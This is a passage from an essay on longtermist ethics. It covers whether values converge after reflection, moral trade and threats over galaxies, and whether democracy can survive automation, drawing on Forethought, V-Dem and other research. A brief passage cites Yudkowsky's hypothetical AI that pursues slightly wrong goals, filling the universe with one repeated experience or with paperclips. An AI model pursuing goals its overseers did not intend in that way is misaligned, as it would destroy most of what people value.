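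These observations suggest that people share some methods of moral reasoning, but they don't show that those methods lead everyone to the same values. Cotton-Barratt himself imagines one society that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staples. Both might ban theft because it hinders making either, but they would still disagree about what to make.

He considers three ways human morality might turn out:

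| Possibility | Cotton-Barratt's probability |
|---|---|
| Each person would end up with significantly different values | 40% |
| Many people would agree, but only because of quirks that humans share | 15% |
| Many people would agree with one another and with some alien minds | 45% |

He finds the second the least likely, though many people expect it. It requires human minds to be similar enough to agree with one another but too different from other minds to agree with them. His confidence in the thesis is higher than 45%, presumably because he also counts a stranger route, in which minds that never meet reason about each other and settle on a common aim. One commenter objected that this route is a bargain, since minds that already agreed would have nothing to bargain about.

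On these figures, there is a 60% chance that many people would agree. If agreement meant that everyone with narrow values soon became generous, the ten-point shift in the 80/20 example would add 2.4 points (0.4 × 6) instead of 6. But Cotton-Barratt is thinking mainly of people who try to be moral and reflective, and they may not be the people in power.

Some disagreements look deeper than they are. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* expects a Catholic and a hedonistic utilitarian, who thinks only pleasure and pain matter, to agree after reflection. Much of their dispute is about facts, such as whether God exists. The commenter expects a lot of agreement about slavery and less about matters of taste such as ice cream.

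New knowledge can also change the concepts people use to state their values. Richard Ngo's *Science-informed normativity* (2022) describes two extremes. Very different values might turn out to concern the same thing, or similar values might diverge widely because of small differences in how people restate them in new terms. For example, an egoist might conclude that no deep fact separates her future self from a stranger, and start caring about everyone's happiness. Two people who both want to protect human life might disagree completely once someone can copy a mind onto a computer, if only one of them thinks the copy is alive.

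### Would people act on the moral truth?

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that convergence is unlikely to be enough for a mostly great future. Most people with power would have to reach the same accurate moral view and be motivated by it. They would also need to want whatever is best, even if it was unexpected. Suppose Alice helps the poor because she thinks this is the best thing she can do. She wants whatever is best only if she would switch to another cause on learning that it was better.

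People already agree about a lot, but mostly about things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as health, wealth and freedom. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect this agreement to break down once people have plenty of all three. For example, the main theories of wellbeing would then start to imply different ways to live.

People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Two friends who set out from the same spot and walk ten metres will still be close together, whichever directions they choose, but after 100 miles they may be very far apart. If they walk in straight lines, the gap grows in proportion to the distance, so it becomes about 16,000 times as large. Forethought also models reflection as a random walk, in which the expected gap grows with the square root of time, so walking 16,000 times as long makes it only about 127 times as large. Both models assume that nothing draws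 the walkers together. If good arguments pull everyone towards the same point, the gap might shrink instead, and we can't tell from the first ten metres which will happen.

Such a pull is more likely if moral realism is true, but Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the moral truth to seem strange, even alien, to most people. Philosophers disagree about whether believing that something is wrong necessarily gives a person some motive to avoid it. If it does, people may avoid learning truths that would make them act against their own interests, as some avoid lectures on giving to charity. If it doesn't, people may accept the truth and ignore it, as many already do when they agree that they should give more.

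Advanced AI could run billions of simulated reflections for each person, with each reflection lasting millions of years, and would correct many factual mistakes. But people might choose AI advisers who share their outlook, as politicians do with human advisers. They might also reject good advice. If you learned that after ages of reflection you would no longer think your partner's interests deserve special weight, you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present. An AI could try to explain the reasoning, but Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

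People do sometimes make sacrifices to act on their moral conclusions, as in Britain's campaign against other countries' slave trades, even if parliamentary politics sustained that campaign. But a few determined reformers were enough to start it, whereas convergence of this kind requires most people with power to care.

### What would people agree on if there is no moral truth?

Under antirealism, people might be more willing to act on their considered values, because those values would be closer to what they already wanted, but they would have less reason to agree with each other. Even two committed utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. Other people would also have to decide whether beauty or nature matters for its own sake, and how much happiness it is worth. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching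 the same answers to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomically large haystack.

People who reflect on their values have to choose how to do it. They must decide how much weight to give their intuitions about particular cases and how much to give a theory's simplicity. They must also decide whether to keep following an argument when its conclusion feels too unlike them. If there is no correct way to reflect, two people can make these choices differently without either making a mistake.

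Suppose two people must settle 20 such questions and have an 80% chance of agreeing on each, independently of the others. The chance that they agree on all 20 is 0.8^20, or about 1%, though on average they would still agree on 16. So the argument is strong if a single disagreement can ruin a future by one side's standards, as it can when only a narrow range of futures counts as good, and weak if getting most things right is good enough.

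### Would wealth make people more generous?

Even people who care only a little about doing good might spend most of a vast fortune on it. A second house adds less to most people's lives than the first, and a hundredth adds almost nothing, but the hundredth life someone saves is worth as much as the first. So we would expect people to spend more of their money on others as they get richer.

Forethought finds little sign of this among the very rich. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. This comparison may understate their generosity, because they reinvest most of their income. Giving might be 20–50% of what they spend.

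Some selfish desires also have no natural limit. A person might want to collect galaxies as others collect stamps, or to have more shrines to himself than a rival has. If such desires are common, generous people will still have to compete with many others for resources, even in a very wealthy society.

### How different are human values?

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that value is fragile. For example, a powerful AI that had nearly all of our values but lacked our dislike of boredom might fill the universe with one perfect experience repeated forever. He thinks such a future would be almost worthless. A standard example of an AI with the wrong goals is a "paperclipper", which turns everything it can reach into paperclips.

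In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Joe Carlsmith asks why the same argument wouldn't apply between people. Some of his friends would be happy with a future of endlessly repeated bliss. If they still wanted it after reflection, they would be little better than paperclippers by Yudkowsky's standards. Utilitarians might also split into many groups with slightly different ideas of the best pleasure, and each might see the others' futures as nearly worthless.

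Carlsmith borrows a comparison from the blogger Scott Alexander. Several lines of the San Francisco Bay Area's rail network share the same track for many stops, then separate and end in different cities, so the choice of train matters only to passengers traveling beyond the shared stops. Similarly, most moral views condemn stealing from the poor, because people developed them to fit the same familiar cases, but they may recommend completely different things to someone with the power to rearrange galaxies.

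Taken to its limit, the argument implies that each of us should trust nobody else with the future. It even implies that we shouldn't trust ourselves tomorrow, since a book or a love affair might change our values slightly. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and thinks a great many people would make a future far better than one full of paperclips. But he points out that nobody has properly defended the convenient assumption that people would agree after reflection. He also thinks the danger comes largely from imagining anyone with unlimited power. People with different values live together today partly because none of them can impose their ideals on everyone else.

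Readers who replied to Carlsmith on LessWrong saw more reason for hope because many people want others to get what those others want. If part of my ideal future is that you live by your ideals, pursuing mine harder does not move the future away from yours. Even selfish people can sometimes support the same plan. People who each want only their own dinner, for example, can all support a machine that feeds everyone. One reader wrote that values sometimes need only to be included, without being in control.

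This reply is less convincing for beings that can't say what they want, such as chickens.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that each of us should act mainly as if people, aliens and AIs would largely agree after reflection, unless we think this very unlikely. They favour this over seeking as much power as possible in case no one else would ever share our considered values. They imagine a person with a billionth of the world's power. If no one else would ever share her values, she expects a future worth a hundred-millionth of what she could achieve with all the power, and increasing her power a hundredfold would raise this to a millionth. If others would largely agree with her, a future in which humanity survives is worth 10% of the best future. She could then add just as much value by raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000, which Moorhouse and MacAskill think she could do.

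Cotton-Barratt gives similar advice. A commenter replied that whether minds converge is a fact we haven't worked out rather than a matter of luck, and that it is unclear how we should weigh such possibilities. Cotton-Barratt called this a great point.

### Have values been converging?

Huemer takes the spread of liberal values over several centuries as evidence that people are discovering moral truths. Forethought cites a study that complicates this picture for recent decades, but hasn't checked its methods. In *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev used World Values Survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries, collected between 1981 and 2022. They chose 40 questions about values that appeared in all seven rounds of the survey, and calculated how much the countries' average answers to each question varied in each round. If values were converging,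 this variation should have shrunk over time.

The spread between countries grew for 27 of the 40 questions. It grew most for questions about tolerance and obedience, on which rich Western countries moved away from the rest of the world. It increased by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on whether children should learn obedience. The table shows how two countries moved apart between their first and last surveys. The scores for divorce run from 0 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable).

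| | Australia | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Say obedience is an important quality in children | 39% → 18% | 32% → 49% |
| Average score for divorce | 0.45 → 0.74 | 0.10 → 0.15 |

Rising wealth doesn't explain all of this. Between 2000 and 2020, income per person rose from about $25,000 to about $50,000 in both Canada and Hong Kong. The average score for homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half. Meanwhile, neighbouring countries became more alike.

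Jackson and Medvedev checked whether new countries joining the survey had caused the result. In 33 countries with data from each decade, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but there was no clear change after that. The results might also differ with other questions.

Countries' values can grow further apart for decades even if they will end up the same. Suppose that acceptance of homosexuality rises steadily from 20% to 80% over 60 years in one country, and that another follows the same path 30 years later. The gap between them grows to 30 points, stays there for 30 years and then closes. Someone who surveyed both countries over the first 40 years would find that the gap had widened but recently stopped growing, much as Jackson and Medvedev did. The long delay that Inglehart describes between security and tolerance could produce this pattern, since many people in Hong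 Kong grew up when it was much poorer, but it wouldn't explain why more Pakistanis came to value obedience.

The study therefore doesn't refute Huemer, who describes a trend that covers centuries and includes laws as well as opinions. But it shows that trade and shared media have not been enough to make values converge within a lifetime. Forethought warns that even if liberal values resume their spread, the causes may not last. For example, liberal values may have spread because they suit industrial economies, and AI could produce an economy in which human work has no value. Few of the people in these surveys had reflected for long, so we can't infer much from either convergence or divergence about where reflection would lead.

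### Dividing the galaxies

People who disagree can sometimes both get what they want. If Annie cares most about recycling and Bob cares most about litter, Bob can agree to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both will think the world is better. Toby Ord calls this moral trade.

Moorhouse and MacAskill apply the idea to the 20 billion galaxies humanity might reach. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and would be content with one galaxy, while a small group of total utilitarians wants to fill as much of space as possible with happy lives. The majority could take the Milky Way and the utilitarians everything else, and each group would get nearly all of what it wanted. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* gives another version, in which environmentalists keep the Earth and utilitarians settle distant galaxies.

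The utilitarians need something to offer. If they start with 1% of every galaxy, they can trade their share of the Milky Way for the majority's share of all the others. The majority gains as long as it values that extra 1% of its home galaxy more than billions of galaxies it doesn't plan to use. AI could help find such deals and enforce them so that neither side can back out.

Deals are much harder if both groups want as many galaxies as possible, but the groups may still find a shared use for some of them. If one values happiness and the other wisdom, for example, they could create people who are both happy and wise. In the table, one group has 1% of the resources, and the other has 99% and will accept any deal that leaves it no worse off. The table shows how much of its best possible future the first group could get, by its own standards.

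| What the groups want | Without a deal | With a deal |
|---|---|---|
| The majority needs only the Milky Way | 1% | almost 100% |
| Both want every galaxy, and each finds the other's use worthless | 1% | 1% |
| Both want every galaxy, and a shared use gives each 90% of what it wants | 1% | 9% |

In the last case, the groups devote a tenth of the galaxies to the shared use. The majority loses a tenth of the value of those galaxies, or 1% of the total, and gains the same amount from the minority's 1%. The minority gets 90% of the value of those galaxies, or 9% of the total. If each group had started with half the resources, they could have put every galaxy to the shared use and each raised their value from 50% to 90%. A compromise that works well for two equal groups may therefore leave a small group with very little.

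Similar values can make trade harder. Two people who each want the universe filled with worship of a different god have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

What people with the best values can achieve therefore depends on how many others also have unlimited desires. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that if one person in 1,000 has the right altruistic values, such people will make up about 1% of everyone with unlimited desires. If no shared use of resources is possible and value is proportional to resources, the future would be worth about 1% as much as the best future.

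People with different values may find it easier to make a deal early. People with modest wealth might happily give up distant galaxies for a comfortable life. Once they have everything they want on Earth, they may start wanting galaxies too. But an early deal would fix the division of resources before people had much time to reflect.

### Threats

Bargaining gives people a reason to make threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat millions of them unless Bob hands over some of his resources. Whether Bob gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

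Carrying out even a few threats could destroy much of the future's value. Suppose people use 95% of their resources well and 5% to carry out threats. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, the top of MacAskill's range, the future is worth 95 − 50 = 45 out of 100, so it is no longer mostly great. Suffering might also take fewer resources to produce than happiness. If everyone gives in to threats, nobody carries one out, but those who care most about others lose their resources to those who care least. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats themselves.

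Whether bargaining leads to a mostly great future therefore depends on which moral view is right and on whether people can prevent threats. The table summarises Moorhouse and MacAskill's judgements for the kinds of view that make the target wide or narrow.

| Moral view | If people carry out some threats | If they carry out none |
|---|---|---|
| Low ceiling on value, bad subtracted from good first, suffering not weighted heavily | likely | likely |
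| The same, but suffering weighted heavily | unlikely | likely |
| Low ceiling, good and bad counted separately | unlikely | likely |
| No ceiling, value proportional to resources | uncertain at best | unlikely without shared uses |

Preventing threats would help on most of these views, so Moorhouse and MacAskill think it is worth a lot of effort. They aren't sure that any legal system could do it, because groups that profit from threats might refuse to accept one. They also say they haven't studied the problem in depth. There is little public writing on it, partly because explaining how threats work might encourage people to make them.

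### Who gets to bargain?

Trade can't help people with good values if none of them has any power to trade with. Suppose one person in 1,000 has such values and those in power are a random sample of everyone. If ten people hold all the power, there is only a 1% chance that at least one of them has good values. If 1,000 people hold it, the chance is 63%, and if 10,000 do, it is nearly 100%. Real rulers are not a random sample, though, and good values may be rarer among people ambitious enough to gain power.

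This is a problem for the idea that a dictator would eventually discover the moral truth and act on it, which a surprising number of readers of Moorhouse and MacAskill's drafts believed. If Moorhouse and MacAskill are right about convergence, how well a world ruled by one person goes depends almost entirely on that person's values, but a world with many powerful groups can do well even if most of them have poor values, as long as some have better ones and the rest are willing to trade.

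Sharing power more widely doesn't guarantee that trade will be possible. A majority could ban the things a minority values most, even if the majority would lose nothing by allowing them. Forethought mentions laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which someone who cares only about pleasure might consider some of the best things money can buy. People might also vote to show loyalty to their group instead of asking which policy is best.

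### MacAskill's estimates

When MacAskill wrote *What We Owe the Future*, he put the expected value of a future in which humanity survives at less than 1% of the best possible. After hearing some of the arguments for convergence and trade, he raised his estimate to nearly 10%, then lowered it slightly to 5–10% after studying them more closely. In Forethought's summary, he credits the increase to the chance that some people will reach the right moral view and trade with everyone else. He calls it a big caveat that his optimism leaves aside the risk of futures with vast amounts of suffering.

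An expected value of 7% could mean that the future will probably be worth about 7%, or that there is a 10% chance of a future worth 70% and a 90% chance of one worth almost nothing. In the second case, a small change in who can bargain, or in whether they can make threats, could matter a great deal. The estimate is a personal judgement. It rose at least fivefold because MacAskill considered new arguments, without new evidence about how people behave, and further arguments could change it by as much again.

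## Is democracy likely to last?

Bargaining can help people with good values only if they have some power, and democracy gives a little power to almost everyone. But democracy is recent, and in 2021 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, asked whether it was a fad. He concluded that it will probably decline over the next few centuries. He counts a state as a democracy if elections choose its most important leaders, at least indirectly, a large share of its people can vote, and officials count their votes more or less accurately and equally.

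### Two centuries out of fifty

The first states appeared about 5,000 years ago, and until the last two centuries nearly all states were dictatorships. According to the most common theory, a small class of priests ruled Uruk, the earliest state. Monarchy came later, spread across the Near East and lasted for thousands of years. A few small Greek states came close to democracy for a couple of centuries. But small states with democratic features tended to lose them as they expanded or came under the influence of larger states.

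Social trends often reverse after a couple of centuries. Europeans began hunting witches in large numbers early in the sixteenth century, killed tens or even hundreds of thousands of people, and had almost stopped by the early eighteenth. Other trends have lasted much longer. Egyptians mummified their dead for about 3,000 years, and the spread of Christianity and Islam has still not reversed. Garfinkel estimated about an 80% chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies in a thousand years than today, assuming people and states still exist.

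A rule that the astrophysicist Richard Gott proposed in 1993 gives a similar result. If something has lasted *P* years, and we have no reason to think we are seeing it near the beginning or end of its life, the chance that it will last at least *N* more years is *P* / (*P* + *N*). If democracy has lasted 200 years, its chance of lasting at least 1,000 more is 200 / (200 + 1,000), or 17%. The rule does not account for anything else we know about democracy, including why it spread.

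One reader objected that Garfinkel's argument conflates how rare democracy has been with how often two-century trends reverse. The long history of dictatorship shows the first, but a few examples can't establish the second, because there would be plenty of examples even if only 5% of such trends reversed. The reader would have stayed closer to 50% until someone had checked. Garfinkel liked the idea of a database of trends that historians have remarked on. For the late Roman Empire, it would include both the rise of Christianity and the worship of the sun god Sol Invictus, which died out. But historians may overlook short-lived trends, so a database could make trends seem more durable than they were.

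If farming economies explain the long history of dictatorship, that history is also weaker evidence that democracy won't last. We then need to know what changed when countries industrialised, and whether the change will last.

### Why industrial elites accepted democracy

Garfinkel relies on a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, which holds that elites lose power under democracy and so resist it unless they fear a revolt more than the policies voters will choose. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel 2026), a review of research on democracy and automation, cites Earl Grey, the prime minister behind Britain's Reform Act of 1832, who reportedly said he aimed "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

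Elites who fear a revolt could promise economic benefits, such as lower rents or free schools, instead of the vote, but they can break that promise once the danger has passed. The promise is more believable if ordinary people can vote, because they can then keep demanding these benefits.

In a farming economy, the rich own land. Farmers can easily divide an estate among themselves, and its owner can't move it abroad, so landowners have good reason to fear voters. Dividing up a car factory would probably wreck it, and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Factory owners need educated workers, so they benefit from some things voters want, such as public schools. Industry also makes revolts more dangerous. Crowds gather more easily in cities, mass armies give ordinary men weapons and training, and a strike in one place can stop production in many others.

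The theory does not explain every case. Garfinkel admits that it leaves out culture, and thinks it captures "some respectable portion of the truth".

### What automation would change

If machines could do all work more cheaply than people, strikes would be pointless, and automated police could put down protests. Most people would live on welfare payments, and the rich on their investments. Voters might then demand much more redistribution, and the rich would no longer get a better workforce in return for funding it. Garfinkel suggests that we may be living in a short period between industrialisation and automation in which democracy can flourish.

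The table illustrates the argument with invented figures, which show how much of its income an elite would lose.

| | Farming economy | Industrial economy | Automated economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if everyone can vote | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Loss from ruling by force | 25% | 40% | 5% |
| Cheaper for the elite | force | democracy | force |

In the last column, the elite would accept democracy only if voters took less than 5% of its income. But if automation made the economy 20 times as large and the elite received nearly all the income, 5% would be about as much as everyone combined earns today. Voters might still ask for more, or the elite might pay the 5% without letting anyone vote, much as the Gulf monarchies use oil money to provide services. Von Knebel thinks autocracies of this kind could be the most stable, because they would also have popular support.

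Automation may come much sooner than Garfinkel assumed. In 2021 he cited a survey in which the average AI researcher thought machines would probably be able to do everything people can within about 150 years. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 expert survey implies roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Von Knebel considers large-scale automation particularly likely in the next 5 to 10 years. But replacing soldiers and police would also require capable robots, which the 2026 survey's definition of AGI leaves out.

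Von Knebel adds that rulers needed people to fight for them. Most universal suffrage laws in Europe came around the time of major wars, when governments wanted willing soldiers and higher taxes. A government with autonomous weapons needs far fewer soldiers, and AI surveillance makes it easier to stop a revolt before it starts. If rebels can get autonomous weapons too, rulers may still have to fear the public, but terrorists could also get them and threaten everyone.

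Democracies have also competed well against dictatorships, but AI could remove some of democracies' advantages. One study that von Knebel cites found that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per person by about 20%. The Soviet Union's planners could not process enough information to run an economy well, but AI might let a central government do so. Von Knebel thinks democracies are more likely to lose their advantage in handling information than any other. Democracies have also won a large share of their wars, partly because leaders who have to face voters are more careful about which wars they start. This caution doesn't depend on human soldiers, so it might survive the automation of armies.

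Von Knebel's review focuses on cases where rulers started the move to democracy, and leaves out revolutions. This may make the calculations of elites look more important than they were. But including revolutions would not make the outlook much better, since automation would make revolutions harder too.

A stronger reply is that the theory explains why rulers give up power, but in a democracy the public already has it. Factory owners who want a dictatorship must first take control of the army and police from an elected government. Voters could also tax automated companies, or put police robots under court control, before most people lose their jobs.

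Rich democracies have rarely fallen. *The End of History Revisited* (Mounk 2020) describes a 1997 finding by the political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi that no democracy had ever fallen in a country with an income per person above Argentina's in 1975, about $14,500 in 2019 dollars. Automation could raise incomes far above that, but this may not protect democracy in the same way, because most of the countries in this record became rich through productive workers. Countries that became rich from oil, which takes few workers to extract, have often stayed autocratic. The record also looks weaker than it did in 1997, since Hungary was well above the threshold when Mounk wrote that its democracy was in its "death throes".

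### Is democracy already declining?

The V-Dem Institute produces the largest dataset on democracy. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Autocracies contained 74% of the world's people, up from 50% in 2005. The share living in countries that were becoming more autocratic rose from 9% to 41%, but this includes people in dictatorships that were becoming harsher. For the first time in over 50 years, V-Dem does not class the United States as a liberal democracy.

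V-Dem asks experts, usually at least five per question, about specific features of a country, such as censorship or violence at elections. A statistical model adjusts for experts who are stricter or less reliable than others. V-Dem uses the adjusted answers, along with facts such as the share of adults who can vote, to score each country on voting rights, elected officials, clean elections, freedom of expression and freedom of association. It multiplies the five scores to get one index, adds them to get another, and averages the two. If elections are completely rigged, the multiplied index is zero however free the press is. V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1, also covers civil liberties and the power of courts and parliament to restrain the government.

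The size of the decline depends on how we average countries.

| Weight given to each country | Peak of the index | Fall since the peak | Level in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.41 in 2012 | 10% | same as 1995 |
| By population | 0.39 in 2003 | 30% | same as 1978 |
| By size of economy | 0.60 in 2000 | over 36% | lowest in over 50 years |

A few large countries have a big effect on the population figures. India, which has about 18% of the world's people, counted as a democracy in 2005 and counts as an autocracy now. This change accounts for roughly three-quarters of the rise from 50% to 74% in the share of people living in autocracies.

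Some political scientists doubt that there has been much of a global decline in democracy. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2024) looked at facts that take little judgement to establish. Ruling parties have lost elections at about the same rate since the late 1990s, and winners' shares of the vote have, if anything, fallen. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders seriously tried to evade term limits in 60 of the 234 cases where they had to leave office, with no clear trend. Governments have jailed more journalists since about 2000, but the number murdered has fallen since about 2008. When Little and Meng combined 12 such indicators, the average country scored almost as high in 2020 as it ever had.

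They suggest that the experts may have become more pessimistic because the news is full of stories about threats to democracy. They accept that democracy may be declining in ways their indicators miss, but think those who claim this need better evidence.

Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, replied for V-Dem that modern autocrats act less obviously, leaving elections in place while weakening the courts and the press. Between 2012 and 2022, V-Dem's electoral index clearly fell in 32 countries, rose in 11 and showed no clear change in more than 100, whereas general pessimism among the experts should have lowered scores nearly everywhere. Scores for free expression also fell more often than scores for elections. Fewer than 1.4% of experts revised their earlier scores, and those who did were not consistently harsher.

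This last test is weak, because an expert who has become stricter may not go back and change old answers. Knutsen and colleagues admit that their model probably couldn't correct for all of a country's experts becoming stricter at once. Still, the uneven pattern of decline is hard to explain by experts' mood alone. Some declines may also not show up in election results. In the United States, V-Dem's score for Congress's power to restrain the president fell by a third in 2025, while its scores for elections stayed the same.

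*Measuring Backsliding with Observables* takes a middle position. It uses easily observed facts to predict what the main democracy indices should show, and finds a decline that began later and was smaller than some of them report. In the average country, democracy had declined modestly at most. These studies appeared before the events of 2025, so we can't use them to check whether the latest fall is as large as V-Dem reports.

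### Do people's values protect democracy?

About three-quarters of people worldwide say that they support democracy. But in the World Values Survey, more than half accept that democracy means people obeying their rulers. In *Why the Future Is Democratic*, Welzel (2021) therefore looks at deeper values, and argues that democracy does best where people hold "emancipative values", which put freedom, choice and equal opportunity above obedience. He measures these values on a scale from 0 to 1, using 12 questions on topics such as women's rights, raising children and free speech. Like Inglehart, he expects these values to spread as countries develop and younger generations replace older ones.

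Welzel thinks governments eventually change to fit their people's values. Argentina, Chile and Czechoslovakia, for example, were far less democratic around 1980 than he would have expected from their people's values, and all three later became democracies. Hungary, Poland and Romania, on the other hand, adopted more democratic institutions than their people's values supported in order to join the European Union, and populists took advantage of this. Welzel says values only change the odds, and much still depends on leaders and events.

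*Why the Future Cannot Be Predicted* (Foa, Mounk and Klassen, 2022) found little sign of these values spreading outside existing democracies. The average score rose only from 0.35 to 0.36 between the first and latest surveys in 29 countries that the American organisation Freedom House did not rate as politically free in 1995. This fits the finding that rich Western countries' values have been moving away from everyone else's.

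They also object that nobody ran these surveys in Chile or Czechoslovakia before 1990. Welzel estimated earlier values from later surveys, much as Ruck and colleagues did. For example, he uses the answers that Swedes born in 1960 gave in 2010 to estimate Sweden's values in 1995, when they were 35. He then lowers each estimate a little for every year it goes back, because people of all ages have become more liberal over time. Foa and colleagues argue that this method produces a rising trend whatever the real surveys show. It implies that Germans became more liberal in the 1930s, and Iranians in the 1980s.

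Welzel reports a correlation of 0.95 between his estimates and survey scores in 446 cases where both exist. But most of this correlation could come from lasting differences between countries. The estimates can correctly place Sweden far above Pakistan and still be wrong about whether Pakistan's score is rising or falling.

Foa and colleagues also tested whether the gap between a country's values and its government in 2013 predicted what happened next.

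| Change the gap predicted | Countries | Moved as predicted | No change | Moved the other way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More democratic | 37 | 7 | 21 | 9 |
| Less democratic | 40 | 13 | 21 | 6 |

Of the 35 countries that changed, 20 (57%) moved in the predicted direction, which is barely better than guessing. Eight years is a short test for a theory about generations, but Welzel also uses the theory to explain recent declines, so we should expect it to do better than this. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2022) respond in *Why the Future Is (Still) Democratic* that support for democracy is stable worldwide and that younger generations are still becoming more liberal. Foa and colleagues also see good reasons to expect more countries to become democratic, but don't think we can use these values to predict which ones, or when.

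Even if Welzel is right, automation could break the link between values and government. Dictators have to worry about their people's values because people can protest, refuse to work or refuse to shoot. A dictator with loyal machines could ignore those values. Cultural change may also be too slow, since people can take decades to become more tolerant after their lives become secure. It helps that many of the people who will own or command the machines grew up with liberal values, but a few who didn't might be enough to seize power.

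### A bad few decades or a permanent loss?

Democracy has declined and recovered before. Mounk cites Samuel Huntington's observation that democracy spreads in waves, each followed by a reverse wave. Fascists destroyed many democracies between the world wars, and many new African democracies fell in the 1960s, but democracy later spread further than ever. Mounk warns that assuming democracy is doomed would be as rash as assuming in the 1990s that it had won.

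Under the model of how societies lose and recover moral gains, a temporary decline in democracy might matter little in the long run. Suppose that 49% of countries are democracies, as in V-Dem's count, and that each year 1% of democracies fail and 2% of autocracies become democratic. The share of democracies then rises towards 2 / (1 + 2), or 67%. If a sudden crisis cut the share from 49% to 35% but left the yearly rates unchanged, the share a century later would be less than one percentage point lower than it would have been without the crisis.

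A lasting change in the rates matters much more. In the next table, 1% of democracies still fail each year, but the rate at which autocracies become democratic varies.

| Autocracies that become democratic each year | Democracies after 20 years | After 100 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 57% | 66% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 41% | 22% | 9% |
| None | 40% | 18% | 0.3% |

If automation made dictatorships nearly impossible to overthrow, democracy could therefore almost disappear without a sudden collapse. We might not notice for a long time how serious the problem was. After 20 years, the last two rows differ by only one point, which is too little for V-Dem or anyone else to measure reliably.

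A temporary decline in democracy could become permanent if it happened just before loyal machines replaced soldiers and police. Countries that became dictatorships in the 1930s or 1960s had later chances to become democratic again. If the replacement happens around 2050, a country that is a dictatorship then may never get another chance, even if it was a democracy ten years earlier.

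## Would the end of democracy change the expected value of the far future?

Losing democracy permanently would lower the value of the far future only if democracies lead to better futures than whatever replaces them. Many people value democracy whatever its results because they think everyone has a right to a say in what their government does, but they can still doubt that voting today will make life better in a million years.

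Suppose that when values become fixed, either many people share power or one person holds all of it. In an invented example, plural rule yields 8% of the value of the best possible future on average, which is within MacAskill's range of 5–10%, and one-person rule yields 3%. If the chance of one-person rule is 30%, the expected value of the future is

0.7 × 8% + 0.3 × 3% = 6.5%.

If people manage to cut that chance to 20%, the expected value rises to

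0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 3% = 7.0%.

A change of half a percentage point is a thirteenth of the future's previous expected value. The size of the change depends on how much that value differs between the two kinds of rule.

| Value under one-person rule | Expected value if its chance is 30% | Expected value if its chance is 20% | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6.5% | 7.0% | 0.5 points |
| 7.5% | 7.85% | 7.9% | 0.05 points |
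| −2% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 1 point |

In the second row, the gap and the gain are both a tenth as large. In the last row, the sole ruler has a 3% chance of creating the best possible future, a 5% chance of creating one that is as bad as the best is good, and a 92% chance of creating one with zero value.

Plural rule can exist without democracy. A thousand rich families could share power without letting anyone else vote, or fifty dictators could each rule a country. But voters, courts and parliaments are major obstacles to anyone who wants sole power, so the end of democracy would probably make one-person rule more likely.

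### Whose interests count?

Leaders who need votes have a reason to look after voters. *What Democracy Does … And Does Not Do* (Tudor, 2025) reviews the evidence that democracies do this. One study of countries between 1962 and 2002 found 17 fewer infant deaths per 1,000 births in democracies than in comparable autocracies. A study in sub-Saharan Africa compared babies born to the same mother and found that fewer died after a multiparty election brought in a new leader, but that an election that kept the old leader made no difference. Democracies also provide more years of schooling, though not always better schooling. Tudor warns that countries do not become democracies at random, so other causes may explain part of these differences.

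The benefits of democracy tend to go to people whose votes matter. In Africa, infant deaths fell only in rural areas, where most voters live. Poor and marginalised people gain less than others. Democracies with powerful landowners provide less schooling than the average autocracy, because landowners want cheap labour. This is worrying for anyone who can't vote at all, including animals and people not yet born.

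Democracies have treated people without votes terribly. Athenian citizens debated and voted in person while enslaved people worked their silver mines. In 1860, slaveholders in the United States held nearly four million people in slavery. The Constitution gave the slave states extra seats in Congress by counting three-fifths of the people they enslaved, none of whom could vote.

Tsar Alexander II, an autocrat, freed more than 20 million Russian serfs in 1861, four years before the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in the United States, and without a civil war. Most landowners disliked the reform, and a parliament of landowners would probably have rejected it. Concern for the serfs was not his only motive. Russia had just lost the Crimean War, and he had told Moscow's nobles that it was better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait for it to abolish itself from below. The same autocracy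 had bound peasants to the land by law in 1649, and it made the people it freed pay for their land for decades. An autocrat can overrule people who profit from a wrong, but he can also side with them, as Napoleon did when he restored slavery.

Neither democracies nor autocracies have protected farm animals well. Factory farming developed largely in democracies, but China now keeps about half of the world's pigs, some of them in tower blocks more than 20 storeys high. Democracy helps animals mainly by letting their advocates campaign, and those campaigns can succeed or fail. In 2018, about 63% of Californian voters backed a ban on selling eggs and pork from closely confined animals, but in 2022 about 63% of Swiss voters rejected a plan to end factory farming.

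### Criticism and correction

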